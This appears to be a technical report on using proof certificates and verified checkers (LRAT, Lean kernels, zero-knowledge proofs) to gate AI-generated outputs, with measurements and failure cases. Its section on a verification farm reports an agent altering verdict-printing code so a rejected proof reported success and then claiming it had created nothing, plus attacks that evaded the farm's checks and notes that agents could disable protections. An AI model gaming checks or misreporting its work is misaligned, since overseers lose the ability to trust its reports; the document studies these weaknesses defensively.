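Proving that a formal checker accepted an output uses the same cryptography as proving inference, but gives a much stronger result. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh published zkPi, which produces succinct proofs that a theorem has a valid proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. If an AI states that a program never writes outside its own memory, a proof of inference shows that the AI made that statement, while a zkPi proof shows that the statement follows from Lean's axioms.

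zkPi works only on fairly small theorems. Within 4.5 minutes per theorem, it handled 57.9 per cent of those in Lean's standard library and 14.1 per cent of those in mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. It also omits parts of Lean's logic. One is quotient types, which treat different objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. Another is the rule that a function f equals the function that takes x and returns f(x). Its designers built the circuits by hand, so each missing feature means more design work. A zkVM could run an existing Lean checker with all its features, but would then have to prove every cycle of that checker's run.

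Unless the original proof is secret or too long for the gate's checker to read, running the ordinary checker takes less computation than using a cryptographic proof and adds no cryptography to the trusted base.

### How these systems fail

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov reported an attack on hashed challenges that is closer to practical use than Goldwasser and Kalai's artificial examples. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier calls the affected cases "still highly contrived" and expects no practical break, although the result removes hope of a general proof that the hashing step is safe.

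Some proof systems also depend on secret numbers created during setup, and whoever runs the setup may be able to forge proofs. Lim and Yong created theirs locally, which is fine for measuring speed but not for a gate that decides whether to accept an AI's outputs. The AI system that generates those outputs must have no access to the setup.

An error in a circuit can let a false result pass without any advance in cryptography. If the designer in the addition example forgot to check that c is below 256, the equation above would accept 300 as a byte. The proof would then correctly show that the equations hold, even though the sum is wrong. A missing equation is easy to overlook because every honest run still passes.

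The compiler is another weak point. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines bugs in the compilers that translate a developer's code into a zkVM's instructions. The zkVM proves that those instructions ran correctly, so if the translation is wrong, the proof is valid for a program that nobody intended to run. The compiler is therefore part of the trusted base, and SP1 uses LLVM, which is large and general-purpose. A small instruction set reduces the risk somewhat. For example, SP1 has no floating-point instructions, so bugs in how a compiler generates them can't affect it.

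Several groups now use Lean to rule out circuit errors. In May 2025 Nethermind extracted the equations from SP1's addition and subtraction unit and proved that they allow only the correct 32-bit sum. By late June 2026, *SP1 Lean* had extended such proofs to SP1's units for arithmetic, memory access and branching. For each unit, a Lean theorem shows that any row satisfying the equations gives the result specified in the official model of the processor. Further proofs confirm that these are the equations in SP1's code.

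Five proofs about completeness were still unfinished, so SP1 might reject some correct runs. These gaps don't weaken the soundness theorems. The project does not yet verify the zkVM end to end, and users still have to trust the processor model, the language that describes the circuits, and Lean.

The cryptographic protocols need proofs of their own. *ArkLib*, a growing Lean library, collects such proofs, including one for sum-check. It is part of a wider effort, backed by the Ethereum Foundation, to verify zkVMs for Ethereum. AI systems have written some of the proofs in that effort, and Lean's kernel checks each one.

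## Measurements: certificates from solvers that no solution exists

A satisfiability solver's report that no assignment makes a formula true is a coNP claim, and some such claims may have no short certificate. Solvers have nevertheless produced checkable evidence that many formulas are unsatisfiable. The SAT Competition, which compares solvers, counts an answer of "unsatisfiable" only if the solver also supplies a proof that a checker can confirm.

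### How a solver's proof works

Researchers call each bracket of a formula a clause. If all but one of a clause's entries are false, the last entry must be true. Unit propagation applies this rule repeatedly until no clause forces anything new, or until some clause has only false entries, which is a conflict.

A modern solver guesses values for some variables and propagates the consequences. When it reaches a conflict, it works out a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible, and adds that clause to the formula. If it derives the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, the original formula has no satisfying assignment. The learned clauses, listed in order, form a clausal proof.

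To check a learned clause, the checker assumes that all its entries are false and propagates. A conflict shows that the earlier clauses can't all be true while the new one is false, so the new clause follows from them. Iser and Schreiber note in *Practical SAT Solving* (2025) that almost all the clauses produced by CaDiCaL, a leading solver, pass this test.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

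1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each of the four possible assignments violates one of them. A proof needs two more steps:

- Step 5 adds the clause "x". Assume that x is false. Clause 1 forces y to be true, and then both entries of clause 2 are false.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, so there is nothing to assume. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and then both entries of clause 4 are false.

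### DRAT and LRAT

Solvers have mostly written their proofs in the DRAT format, which lists the clauses the solver learns and those it deletes. DRAT doesn't record why a learned clause follows, so the checker has to search for the clauses that produce the conflict. This is easy with four clauses but slow with millions. The checker also needs much the same data structures as the solver, which makes it hard to keep simple.

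*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, which numbers the clauses and gives each step a hint that lists the clauses to use, in order. The table shows both versions of the example. The number 1 stands for x, and each 0 marks the end of a list.

| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Add "x" | 1 0 | 5 1 0 1 2 0 |
| Add the empty clause | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 |

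The first LRAT line means "clause 5 is x, by clauses 1 and 2". The checker looks up those clauses and confirms that the first forces a value and that the second then has only false entries. Nobody has to trust the hints, because a wrong one only causes a rejection.

A checker that does not have to search is small enough to verify formally. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built one verified LRAT checker in the proof assistant Coq and another in the theorem prover ACL2. Philipp's later version specifies LRAT checking in 26 lines.

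Both formats also allow steps that don't follow from the earlier clauses, as long as the steps can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A proof can introduce abbreviations this way. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) point out in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that these steps make DRAT as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial factor. Pigeonhole formulas, whose plain resolution proofs are impractically long, therefore have DRAT proofs of manageable length.

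### The cost of checking

For years, a separate, untrusted program reconstructed the hints after the solver had finished, which could take longer than solving the problem. In *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) changed CaDiCaL to record the hints as it works. They compared three ways of certifying its answers on 127 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition.

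| What the solver writes | Average extra time for certification, compared with solving alone |
|---|---|
| DRAT, no hints | 180% |
| FRAT, hints for some steps | 125% |
| LRAT, hints for every step | 30% |

CaDiCaL ran only about 5 per cent slower when it recorded every hint than when it wrote a DRAT proof. When it left out even some of the hints, another program had to fill them in. On one group of problems that CaDiCaL solved in under ten minutes, that program never finished within the time limit. When Pollitt and colleagues ran one of these problems on a faster computer, filling in the hints took nearly ten hours and expanded the proof from 400 megabytes to 3.8 gigabytes.

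Hints also show which steps a proof doesn't need. A program can start from the empty clause, work backwards, and keep only the clauses that a later step uses. This often made the proofs two to three times smaller. For one family of sudoku problems, 99 per cent of the proof was unnecessary.

Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes a verified checker that reads the proof while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store the proof. On 151 competition problems, the checker used about 6 per cent as much computing time as the solver and about 80 per cent as much memory. The result arrived 10 per cent later than it would have without a proof. An older verified checker, cake_lpr, used 61 per cent as much time as the solver and failed on 13 of the problems.

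Lammich's verified checker was slightly faster than lrat-trim, the unverified checker by Pollitt and colleagues. Developing it took about 240 hours, including 40 on prototypes. Its soundness theorem covers both the code that reads the formula and the code that checks the proof, but users still have to trust the compiler and a small C program that prints the verdict.

At these rates, a check takes about one-seventeenth as long as the search. For Necula and Lee's packet filters, checking a proof was a thousand to ten thousand times faster than finding it. The gap is smaller for solvers because a solver's proof is largely a record of its search, and the checker has to go through most of what the solver learned. A gate benefits mainly from being able to trust a few thousand lines of code instead of a large, constantly changing solver.

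### Proofs of terabytes and petabytes

Some negative answers take so much computing that their certificates are hard to store. Heule and colleagues asked whether one can divide the numbers from 1 to n into two groups so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. This is possible for n up to 7,824, and a computer can check such a division in a second. The DRAT proof that it is impossible for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

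The solver first split the problem into a million cases, each assigning some of the numbers to groups, so that 800 processor cores could work on them in parallel. Every case has its own proof, and a further proof shows that the cases cover all possibilities. The whole job took about two days.

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) solved a larger problem of a similar kind. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to n so that no equation a + b = c has all three numbers in one colour, where a and b may be equal. With two colours, the largest possible n is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. That leaves no colour for 5, because 1 + 4 = 5 rules out red and 2 + 3 = 5 rules out blue. With five colours, the largest possible n is 160. Proving that 161 is impossible means ruling out more than 10^112 colourings.

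The five colours are interchangeable, so Heule added clauses that fix which colour is which and saved the solver from repeating its work up to 120 times. These clauses don't follow from the original formula, so a separate 35-megabyte proof justifies them using steps that can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

The table gives computing time in processor-years. The middle row is from *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), which reports a second check of the 7,825 result, using a formally verified checker and a forerunner of LRAT.

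| Result | Solving | Adding hints | Checking | Size without hints | Size with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,825, first check | 4.0 | – | 1.8 | almost 200 TB | – |
| 7,825, verified check | 1.4 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 175 TB | 389 TB |
| Schur number five, verified check | 14 | 20.5 | 15.6 | 0.88 PB, compressed | 2.18 PB, compressed |

The second check used the same number of cases as the first and probably skipped the splitting, which had taken more than half of the original solving time. Certifying the Schur result took about two and a half times as much computing as finding it. Both verified checks predate solvers that produce their own hints, so the same work would probably take much less computing today.

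Heule and colleagues compressed their 200-terabyte proof to 14 terabytes, which was still too much to share, so they published 68 gigabytes of instructions for splitting the problem instead. Anyone can give these to a solver, which regenerates the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours, and then check the proof in another 16,000. At a gigabit per second, the uncompressed proof would take more than 18 days to send and the instructions about nine minutes, but the receiver has to repeat over a third of the original solving work. The solver that regenerates the proof need not be trustworthy, since the checker still examines every step.

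The checker can need little memory even when the proof is enormous. In the second check of the 7,825 result, it never used more than 67 megabytes, because it worked through one case at a time instead of holding a whole proof at once.

These proofs show only that a formula has no satisfying assignment, so someone has to make sure that the formula expresses the mathematical question. In both projects a short C program generated the formula, 19 lines long in one case and about a dozen in the other, and people checked the program by reading it. Checking by reading is reasonable for a dozen lines, but less so for the formulas that describe a large piece of software. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) describes a tool that brings the link between formula and question inside Lean. Its worked example states and proves that the limit for four colours is 44. Lean contains the translation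 into a formula, a solver handles eight cases, and the result is a Lean theorem about the original question. The example runs on one processor core in a few minutes.

### A verification farm run by AI agents

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, has used solver certificates to check software that AI systems wrote. The figures come from a single-author preprint about one project, though anyone can rerun the checkers on the certificates.

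Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, translates a program and its specification into formulas that can include arithmetic and data structures. It sends these to the solver z3 and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. Normally nothing checks those results, so z3 and the translation both belong to the trusted base. An AI agent rewarded for getting programs past Verus would also be rewarded for finding a bug in either that lets an incorrect program through.

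Philipp's "verification farm" works as follows.

1. A human decides what to build. AI agents write a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and the human and other agents review it. Software then blocks the agents that implement it from changing it.
2. Agents prove in Isabelle that a checker is sound, and Isabelle generates a working reference checker from the proof.
3. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
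4. A separate agent repeats all the tests from a clean start.
5. A list called a trust manifest records everything that users still have to trust.

The agents, most of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. No human reviewed the code or the proofs.

The Rust checkers were verified with Verus, which relies on z3. To remove that dependence, the agents extended z3 to write a certificate with each answer, and the farm then checked the certificates from the verification of its own checkers. A checker generated by Isabelle also had to accept every certificate, because a faulty Rust checker could wrongly accept the certificates for its own verification.

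The farm certified all 3,726 z3 answers in the test. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them. The other 16, which involved fixed-width binary numbers, went through a separate process with only one checker. The farm also confirmed the last step of Verus's translation for every answer. Verifying the farm's own three checkers produced 95 per cent of the answers, and 17 example programs written by Philipp or an agent produced the rest. As Philipp acknowledges, the complete coverage doesn't predict how the method would do on other people's code.

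Certifying and validating the answers took 1,345 seconds on a laptop, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus's original run. For one of the three checkers, though, certification took seven times as long as Verus had.

The farm also handles answer-set programming, in which a user describes a problem by rules and a solver looks for solutions. The solver may report that no solution exists or that a particular one is the best. The agents changed the solver clingo so that it writes proofs of its answers, which increased its running time by about 16 per cent. Of 15,693 runs with supported settings, 15,662 produced a proof that both checkers accepted, and the other 31 produced no valid proof.

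The trusted base is much larger than the 26-line specification of LRAT. It includes almost 15,000 lines of specifications, parsers, output code and enforcement tools, as well as Isabelle's kernel, several compilers and the part of Verus that first translates the Rust code. Philipp knows of three bugs in that part of Verus that let it accept false claims about a program. In such a case, the farm would correctly certify the solver's answer, but the question given to the solver would not match the original claim about the program.

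### Defects in checkers and solvers

Comparing the verified checkers with other tools exposed defects in three widely used, unverified proof checkers. Each accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable:

- lrat-check accepted a proof that consisted of the empty clause with no hints at all.
- lrat-trim accepted a proof that used the clause "x or not x" as if it forced a value.
- drat-trim read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it took variable 010 for variable 8 and found a contradiction that wasn't there.

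Heule had used drat-trim to add the hints to the Schur proof. A bug of this kind couldn't have made that result wrong, because a verified checker tested the hints afterwards.

The farm's work also revealed defects in five solvers. Four of them, z3, Boolector, Bitwuzla and clasp (the search engine inside clingo), sometimes reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. In one of the z3 errors, the problem was to find a set B that contains 0, has no members outside {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four members when combined with itself. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} works, but z3 reported "unsatisfiable" with its ordinary settings. clasp also reported a solution as the best when a better one existed.

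The fifth solver, Sundance, produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. Its input contained a temporary assumption that x = 1, a command withdrawing that assumption, and then an assertion that x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable" and correctly proved that x can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepts that proof. To prevent this, a gate has to build the formula from the original input instead of taking it from the solver.

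Some of the tools' maintainers have backed up the findings. Philipp reported defects in five of the tools on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the maintainers of clasp had fixed both defects reported to them, and the maintainers of z3 had closed all three of their reports, two with fixes. By then, the maintainers of lrat-trim had also confirmed the error in its latest release, but those of drat-trim had not yet replied.

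### Attacks on the farm

Philipp also tested whether planted faults could get past the farm. The first plan was to have AI agents invent their own attacks, but their safety training made them refuse or stop, so an agent compiled a fixed list instead. The farm stopped all five false LRAT proofs and all 39 attacks on the translation between Verus and z3, but 14 of the 17 attacks on the software and rules around the checkers succeeded.

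The successful attacks exploited five weaknesses. Protection for the specifications covered only some ways of changing a file. Two gaps let forbidden shortcuts in a proof escape the scan for them. Nothing detected tests that could never fail. The code that prints the verdict was outside the verified part, so a checker could reject a proof and still report success. One agent made a change of this last kind before the first plan ended, then reported that it had created nothing. The sixth weakness was that the check on Verus's translation was optional and ran only because the agents' instructions asked for it. An agent found this by searching for every place where the farm ran the check.

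After repairs, the farm stopped every attack on the list, but this is limited evidence because the repairs targeted those attacks. The protective software still runs with the same permissions as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable it.

The farm had a clean record on the first 44 attacks, but during development a reviewing agent had written an input that two trusted programs read differently, which led the farm to certify a false answer. Until then, the farm had passed all its own tests. Nearly all the agents run the same model, so a reviewer may well miss the same errors as the agent whose work it reviews.

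Philipp describes one more attack without building it. The LRAT specification requires only soundness, so a checker could satisfy it while secretly rejecting certain valid proofs or leaking its input. Proving that the checker meets the specification can't reveal either problem. A reviewer would have to notice that the specification should have ruled them out.

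## Measurements: finding and checking proofs in Lean

Unlike a solver's proof, which records the search, a finished Lean proof gives only the argument that worked, even if a mathematician or an AI system spent weeks looking for it. The gap between finding and checking can therefore be much wider in Lean. But a Lean proof also leaves out most of the routine calculation, which the checker has to redo, and this sometimes takes a very long time.

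### One theorem from source text to kernel

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, prove a small fact about encryption. The message m and the key k are single bits, each true or false. The function enc returns false if its two inputs are the same and true if they differ. The theorem states that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the message:

`enc (enc m k) k = m`

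The proof that a person types is one line of tactics, which are commands for building a proof:

`cases m <;> cases k <;> rfl`

Lean turns this line into a checked theorem in three steps.

1. Lean runs the tactics. The first splits the goal into one case where m is false and one where m is true, and the second splits each of those by the value of k. The last, `rfl`, claims that both sides of each of the four equations compute to the same value.
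2. The tactics produce a proof term, a complete formal expression that no longer mentions them. Without its type information, the term looks roughly like `fun m k => Bool.rec (Bool.rec rfl rfl k) (Bool.rec rfl rfl k) m`. Here `Bool.rec` selects its first entry if the bit is false and its second if the bit is true. The term is a function that takes any m and k and returns a proof of the equation for those values.
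3. The kernel checks the term. In Lean a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. When m is true and k is false, the inner enc gives true, the outer enc also gives true, and this equals m. The other three cases work the same way, and the kernel accepts.

The first two steps make up elaboration, which also fills in details that the author left out. Nobody has to trust elaboration, because the kernel will reject any bad term that a faulty tactic or a language model produces. Freer and Subramanian put the C++ kernel at about 8,000 lines, far more than Tegmark's 300 lines of Python for Metamath, because each step in Lean's logic takes much more work to check.

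### What a "verification time" measures

Published verification times usually cover Lean's whole processing of a source file, which includes loading libraries, elaboration and the kernel check. For most mathematics, elaboration takes longer than the kernel check. A single call to `simp`, the tactic that simplifies expressions, may try hundreds of rewriting rules, but only the successful ones appear in the proof term. Building Mathlib from source commonly takes hours, so most users download a compiled copy.

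Sometimes the kernel is the slow part. In *Lean 4.22.0 performance regression with kernel type checking*, RexWang (2025) posted a two-line proof that adding the number 1 to the set of squares of 1 to 1,000 leaves the set unchanged. The proof took seconds in older versions of Lean and about 84 seconds from version 4.22.0 on. It finished immediately with an option that skips the kernel check, so the kernel accounted for nearly all of the 84 seconds. A gate can't use that option, because Lean may then accept false theorems.

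A gate can separate elaboration from checking by making the generator elaborate the proof and submit the finished term as a text file. The gate then runs only a checker. These files are long because each part of each expression has its own numbered entry. A participant in *Lean Kernel Arena*, a forum thread started by Breitner (2026), noted that the one-line theorem n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 takes up 572 lines, including the definitions it depends on, such as that of addition.

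### Checking the whole of Mathlib

Lean Kernel Arena is a public comparison of programs that check such files. In late November 2026 it covered 36 checkers. Its tests included 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either verdict is acceptable. The largest test, *Test "mathlib"*, is a file of 5.9 gigabytes and 112.1 million lines that contains all of Mathlib. In March 2026 Freer and Subramanian counted 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions in that library.

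| Checker | Language | Time for Mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 s | 5.0 GB |
| gruszka | Rust | 77 s | 2.7 GB |
| kefir | Rust | 5.7 min | 2.5 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| official kernel | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
| tenet-hs | Haskell | 53.5 min | 11.5 GB |

The arena calculates these times from the number of processor instructions, at a fixed 6 billion per second, so that a faster machine doesn't improve a checker's time. The times therefore don't measure how much a checker gains from running on several cores at once. The official kernel needs about 12 trillion instructions to check Mathlib, which works out to roughly 5 milliseconds for an average theorem or definition.

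Twenty-five of the 36 checkers accepted Mathlib. Two wrongly rejected it, and the other nine declined the test, crashed or ran out of time. The checker rpylean was among the five fastest, at 96 seconds, but it accepted four of the 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nano-lean and gruszka were right on every test that has a correct answer. That is encouraging, though 97 invalid proofs cannot cover everything a capable generator might produce.

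These figures all come from one round, which was still in progress. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* warns that results are only really comparable within a round, because the checkers, the tests, the version of Lean and sometimes the machine change between rounds. In February 2026 there were only five checkers. A later figure for Mathlib may differ simply because Mathlib has grown.

The most useful consequence for a gate is that it can run nano-lean after the official kernel and add only about 3 per cent to the total time. To pass, a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in both.

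### Why some checkers are so much faster

Part of the difference is ordinary engineering. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, explained in Breitner's thread that his program has only one job, so it can use simpler data structures and memory management than the official kernel. An earlier experiment by Chris B (2020), described in *Arena allocation for ITPs*, supports this: a rewritten checker ran about three to four times faster than others after it switched from counting the uses of each object to allocating memory in large blocks. Reusing earlier results also helps. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, this variant of nanoda keeps results from one assumption and reuses them when the next assumption has the same type. It checks Mathlib in 13.1 minutes, against 16.0 for nanoda.

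The rest of the difference comes from choices about what to calculate first. To decide whether two expressions are equal, a kernel can compare their parts or replace a function's name with its definition. Suppose count is a slow function that needs about n² steps for input n. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"* compares count(1000) with count(999 + 1). A kernel that compares the inputs first finds that they agree in about a thousand steps, while one that runs count on both sides needs about a million steps for each.

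The opposite order is better in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/discarded-argument"*. It compares drop(count(200)) with drop(count(201)), where drop ignores its input and always returns 0. Replacing drop with its definition immediately gives 0 on both sides. A kernel that compares the inputs first runs count twice, gets two different numbers, and has to discard the result. The official kernel takes 40 milliseconds on the first test and 169 on this one, including about 32 of start-up time. nano-lean takes 1.4 and 0.6.

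No fixed order is best for both tests. A Lean proof term doesn't record which order to use, so the kernel has to search for a fast one. Lean terms could in principle carry hints, as LRAT proofs do, but the files would be larger.

For some proofs, the choice of checker matters more than all the engineering. The official kernel takes 14 seconds to check one valid 111-kilobyte file, more than 11,000 times as long as nano-lean, which takes about 1.2 milliseconds. At its Mathlib speed, the official kernel would finish a file of that size in about 0.04 seconds. The official kernel can also be the faster checker. On a test called let-fold, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* records 1.93 seconds for nanoda, 31 times as long as the official kernel.

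### What it costs to find the proofs

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, was the first AI system to prove hard competition problems in Lean. It solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. A neural network proposes tactics, Lean runs each one, and a search program selects which partial proofs to extend. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, and trains on them until it can prove the original. This test-time training took up to three days per problem and on the order of hundreds of TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day).

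Other provers write whole proofs and try many times. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, proved 88.9 per cent of a standard set of 244 competition problems with up to 8,192 attempts per problem. Three months later, Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 88.1 per cent with 32 attempts, using a model about a twentieth the size.

Newer systems work more like programmers, writing part of a proof, reading Lean's error messages and revising. In December 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from that year's Putnam competition for undergraduates within nine hours. In January 2026 Numina-Lean-Agent, which runs the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with Lean, solved all 12.

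The time needed to check these proofs depends on how much of Mathlib the checker accepts without rechecking. A strict checker would recheck all of Mathlib along with the new proof, and a competition proof should add very little time to that. The table uses the Mathlib times above to estimate the whole check, a deliberate choice that makes the ratios low.

| Search | Cost of finding | Finding ÷ checking, official kernel | Finding ÷ checking, nano-lean |
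|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, one hard problem, elapsed time | 3 days | 130 | 4,100 |
| AlphaProof, one hard problem, chip time | 100 TPU-days | 4,300 | 137,000 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, eleven problems, elapsed time | 9 hours | 16 | 510 |

Elapsed time understates the work of finding a proof because the provers ran on many chips at once. The chip-time row also understates it, because a TPU performs far more operations per second than the single processor core that runs a checker. If the gate has already checked Mathlib, it needs to check only the new proof. If that takes one second, a three-day search takes about 260,000 times as long as the check.

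Comparing costs in money gives a similar result. At an assumed 5 cents per processor-hour, checking Mathlib with the official kernel costs about 3 cents. Running an agent on one problem with $100 of a commercial model's time would cost more than 3,000 times as much.

These ratios omit several parts of the work of finding proofs. AlphaProof failed on two problems at the same olympiad, and if it used as much computation on each of them as on each of the three it solved, the total per solved problem was two-thirds higher. Training the provers took far more computation than using them on any one problem. The provers also relied on Mathlib, which took hundreds of volunteers years to write. The ratios also omit part of the work of checking, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. That can easily take a person longer than the kernel needs to check all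 of Mathlib.

Even so, the ratios are hundreds of times larger than the 17 to 1 for the best verified solver checker. They support the basic claim behind a gate for one kind of output, proofs that were hard to find but whose steps are easy to calculate.

### Short proofs that are slow to check

A generator can also produce a proof that takes far longer to check than to write. Let 2 stand for the function that takes any operation and performs it twice, and let `not` swap true and false. Then "2 not" swaps twice. In "2 2 not" the first 2 acts on the second, and doubling twice gives four swaps. The number of swaps then grows very quickly:

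| Expression | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| 2 not | 2 |
| 2 2 not | 4 |
| 2 2 2 not | 16 |
| 2 2 2 2 not | 65,536 |
| 2 2 2 2 2 not | 2^65,536 |

The last expression, applied to true, gives true, because an even number of swaps changes nothing. The proof of this can be the single word `rfl`, which means that both sides compute to the same value. But a kernel that carries out the swaps one by one will never finish, because there are 2^65,536 of them, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The exact Lean text is slightly longer, since each 2 acts on a different type, but it still fits on a page.

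Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/church-numerals"* writes numbers the same way, but on a harmless scale. Its 9.6-kilobyte file multiplies 120 by 121 on one side and 121 by 120 on the other, and each side takes 14,520 steps to work out. The official kernel does this in about 50 milliseconds.

A kernel might be written to cancel pairs of swaps, but no kernel can have a shortcut for every case. Richard Statman proved this in 1979 for the simply typed lambda calculus, a small language of functions that Lean's logic contains. Deciding whether two expressions in that language compute to the same result is non-elementary, which means that the worst-case time exceeds 2^n, 2^(2^n) and every other tower of exponents of fixed height, where n is the length of the expressions.

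Lean therefore doesn't fit Cook and Reckhow's definition of a proof system, which requires checking in polynomial time, and a short Lean proof is not always a certificate in the sense of NP. The generator could write out every step of the calculation, as a Metamath proof does, so that checking takes time proportional to the file's length, but for the tower of 2s that file would not fit in the observable universe.

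There is usually another proof that is faster to check. A person would prove the claim by showing that if doing an operation twice has no effect, then doing it any even number of times has no effect. This proof is longer than `rfl`, but the kernel checks it almost instantly. The extra work falls on whoever writes the proof, as a gate's designer would want.

### Proofs that make the kernel compute

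Authors often make the kernel calculate on purpose. To prove that a particular number is prime, they can write a program that tests for primes, prove once that it is correct, and then have the kernel run it. Lean's `decide` tactic works this way. The proof stays short, but the kernel computes slowly. lean-bench's *Compiled code is not the only way Lean evaluates* explains that `decide` uses the kernel's own evaluation method, which is slower than Lean's interpreter. The interpreter can itself be much slower than compiled code.

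Several of Lean's most useful automatic tactics depend on this technique, known as proof by reflection, including `omega`, for arithmetic with whole numbers, and `bv_decide`, for fixed-width binary numbers. *Faster Nat-indexed data structure for kernel reduction* (Breitner, 2024) describes a bottleneck in `bv_decide`, which stored a problem's variables in a plain list that the kernel had to walk along each time it needed one. Looking up each of 1,000 variables once takes about 500,000 steps with a list and about 10,000 with a balanced tree. The slowdown appeared in test cases that Breitner thought might be artificial, but it shows that a detail that would hardly matter in compiled code can take up most of the time in a kernel check.

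Lean also offers a faster option, `native_decide`, which compiles the program and accepts its answer. The compiler then becomes part of the trusted base, which is a serious drawback because the checker's main attraction is that this base is small. Most kernels make a milder compromise by using ordinary fast arithmetic for large whole numbers instead of counting up from zero, so users have to trust that arithmetic as well.

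### Checking millions of candidates

When an AI system learns to prove theorems by trial and error, Lean has to check every attempt, including the failures. Checking can then take a lot of computation in total, even though each check takes little.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made up to 8,192 attempts at each of 244 problems, or about 2 million attempts for a single test, and training needs many more. If Lean takes 5 seconds to process an attempt, 2 million attempts take 116 processor-days. Goedel-Prover-V2's 32 attempts per problem would take 11 processor-hours. A better prover therefore reduces the computation needed for checking proofs as well as for finding them.

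The kernel uses hardly any of that time. At the Mathlib average of 5 milliseconds, 2 million kernel checks would take less than three hours. Loading libraries and running tactics take up the rest. Trainers can save much of that time by keeping Mathlib in memory between attempts, but they then have to trust the loaded copy. Rechecking Mathlib for every attempt would take about four years, even with nano-lean.

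Slow attempts also take a disproportionate share of the time. If one attempt in a hundred ran to a limit of five minutes, those attempts alone would take 69 processor-days. Trainers therefore have a reason to set short limits, and a prover trained under such limits probably learns to avoid proofs that are correct but slow to check, which also makes its output easier for a gate to check. Trainers might also skip the kernel and rely on elaboration alone, but then they would reward any trick that gets a false proof through elaboration. A gate can be stricter than a training run because it checks only the final output.

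### Time limits and what they exclude

A gate can avoid endless calculations by rejecting any proof whose check exceeds a time limit. As with the budgets in Keel, the limit can't make the checker accept anything false. The arena allows 40 seconds for many of its small tests and 68.7 minutes for Mathlib. It counts a checker that runs out of time as having declined the test.

A gate with a time limit also rejects some correct proofs, and how many depends heavily on the checker. Of Lean Kernel Arena's 46 tests designed to measure speed, 38 are valid proofs. The official kernel takes more than 10 seconds on eight of those 38, according to the arena's *Checker "official"*, so a gate with a 10-second limit would reject all eight. nano-lean accepts all 38 in under three seconds, so the same limit would reject none of them. These tests are designed to expose slow behaviour, and the limit would affect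 ordinary proofs much less.

A limit can also make a verdict depend on the version of the software. With a limit of 30 seconds, RexWang's proof about squares would probably pass in Lean versions before 4.22.0 and fail in 4.22.0, although the claim and the proof are the same. In two of the arena's corner cases, both files smaller than 33 kilobytes, the verdict depends on the checker. The official kernel never finishes them within the limit, nano-lean accepts them, and tenet rejects them. A gate that counts instructions instead of seconds, as the arena does for its comparisons, at least gives the same verdict on a busy machine as on an idle one.

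Checkers are incomplete in other ways too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a program that declines any proof using features it doesn't yet support. The program accepts the 54,475 declarations at the core of Lean but runs out of time on Mathlib. In the arena's results it accepted two invalid proofs, although it is described as sound by construction on what it accepts. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, which closely follows the official kernel's design, accepted no invalid proofs but rejected seven of the 150 valid ones.

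A generator can usually get its work released despite a per-proof limit by replacing a long calculation with a more explicit argument. But a hostile generator can still waste the checker's time by submitting proofs that run to the limit. A thousand of them at 40 seconds each would occupy one processor for 11 hours, so a gate also needs to limit each generator's total checking time.

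## Case reports: AI-written proofs too long for anyone to read

In November 2026, volunteers checked an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was about ten times the size of Mathlib, which at 5.9 gigabytes is the largest test in Lean Kernel Arena.

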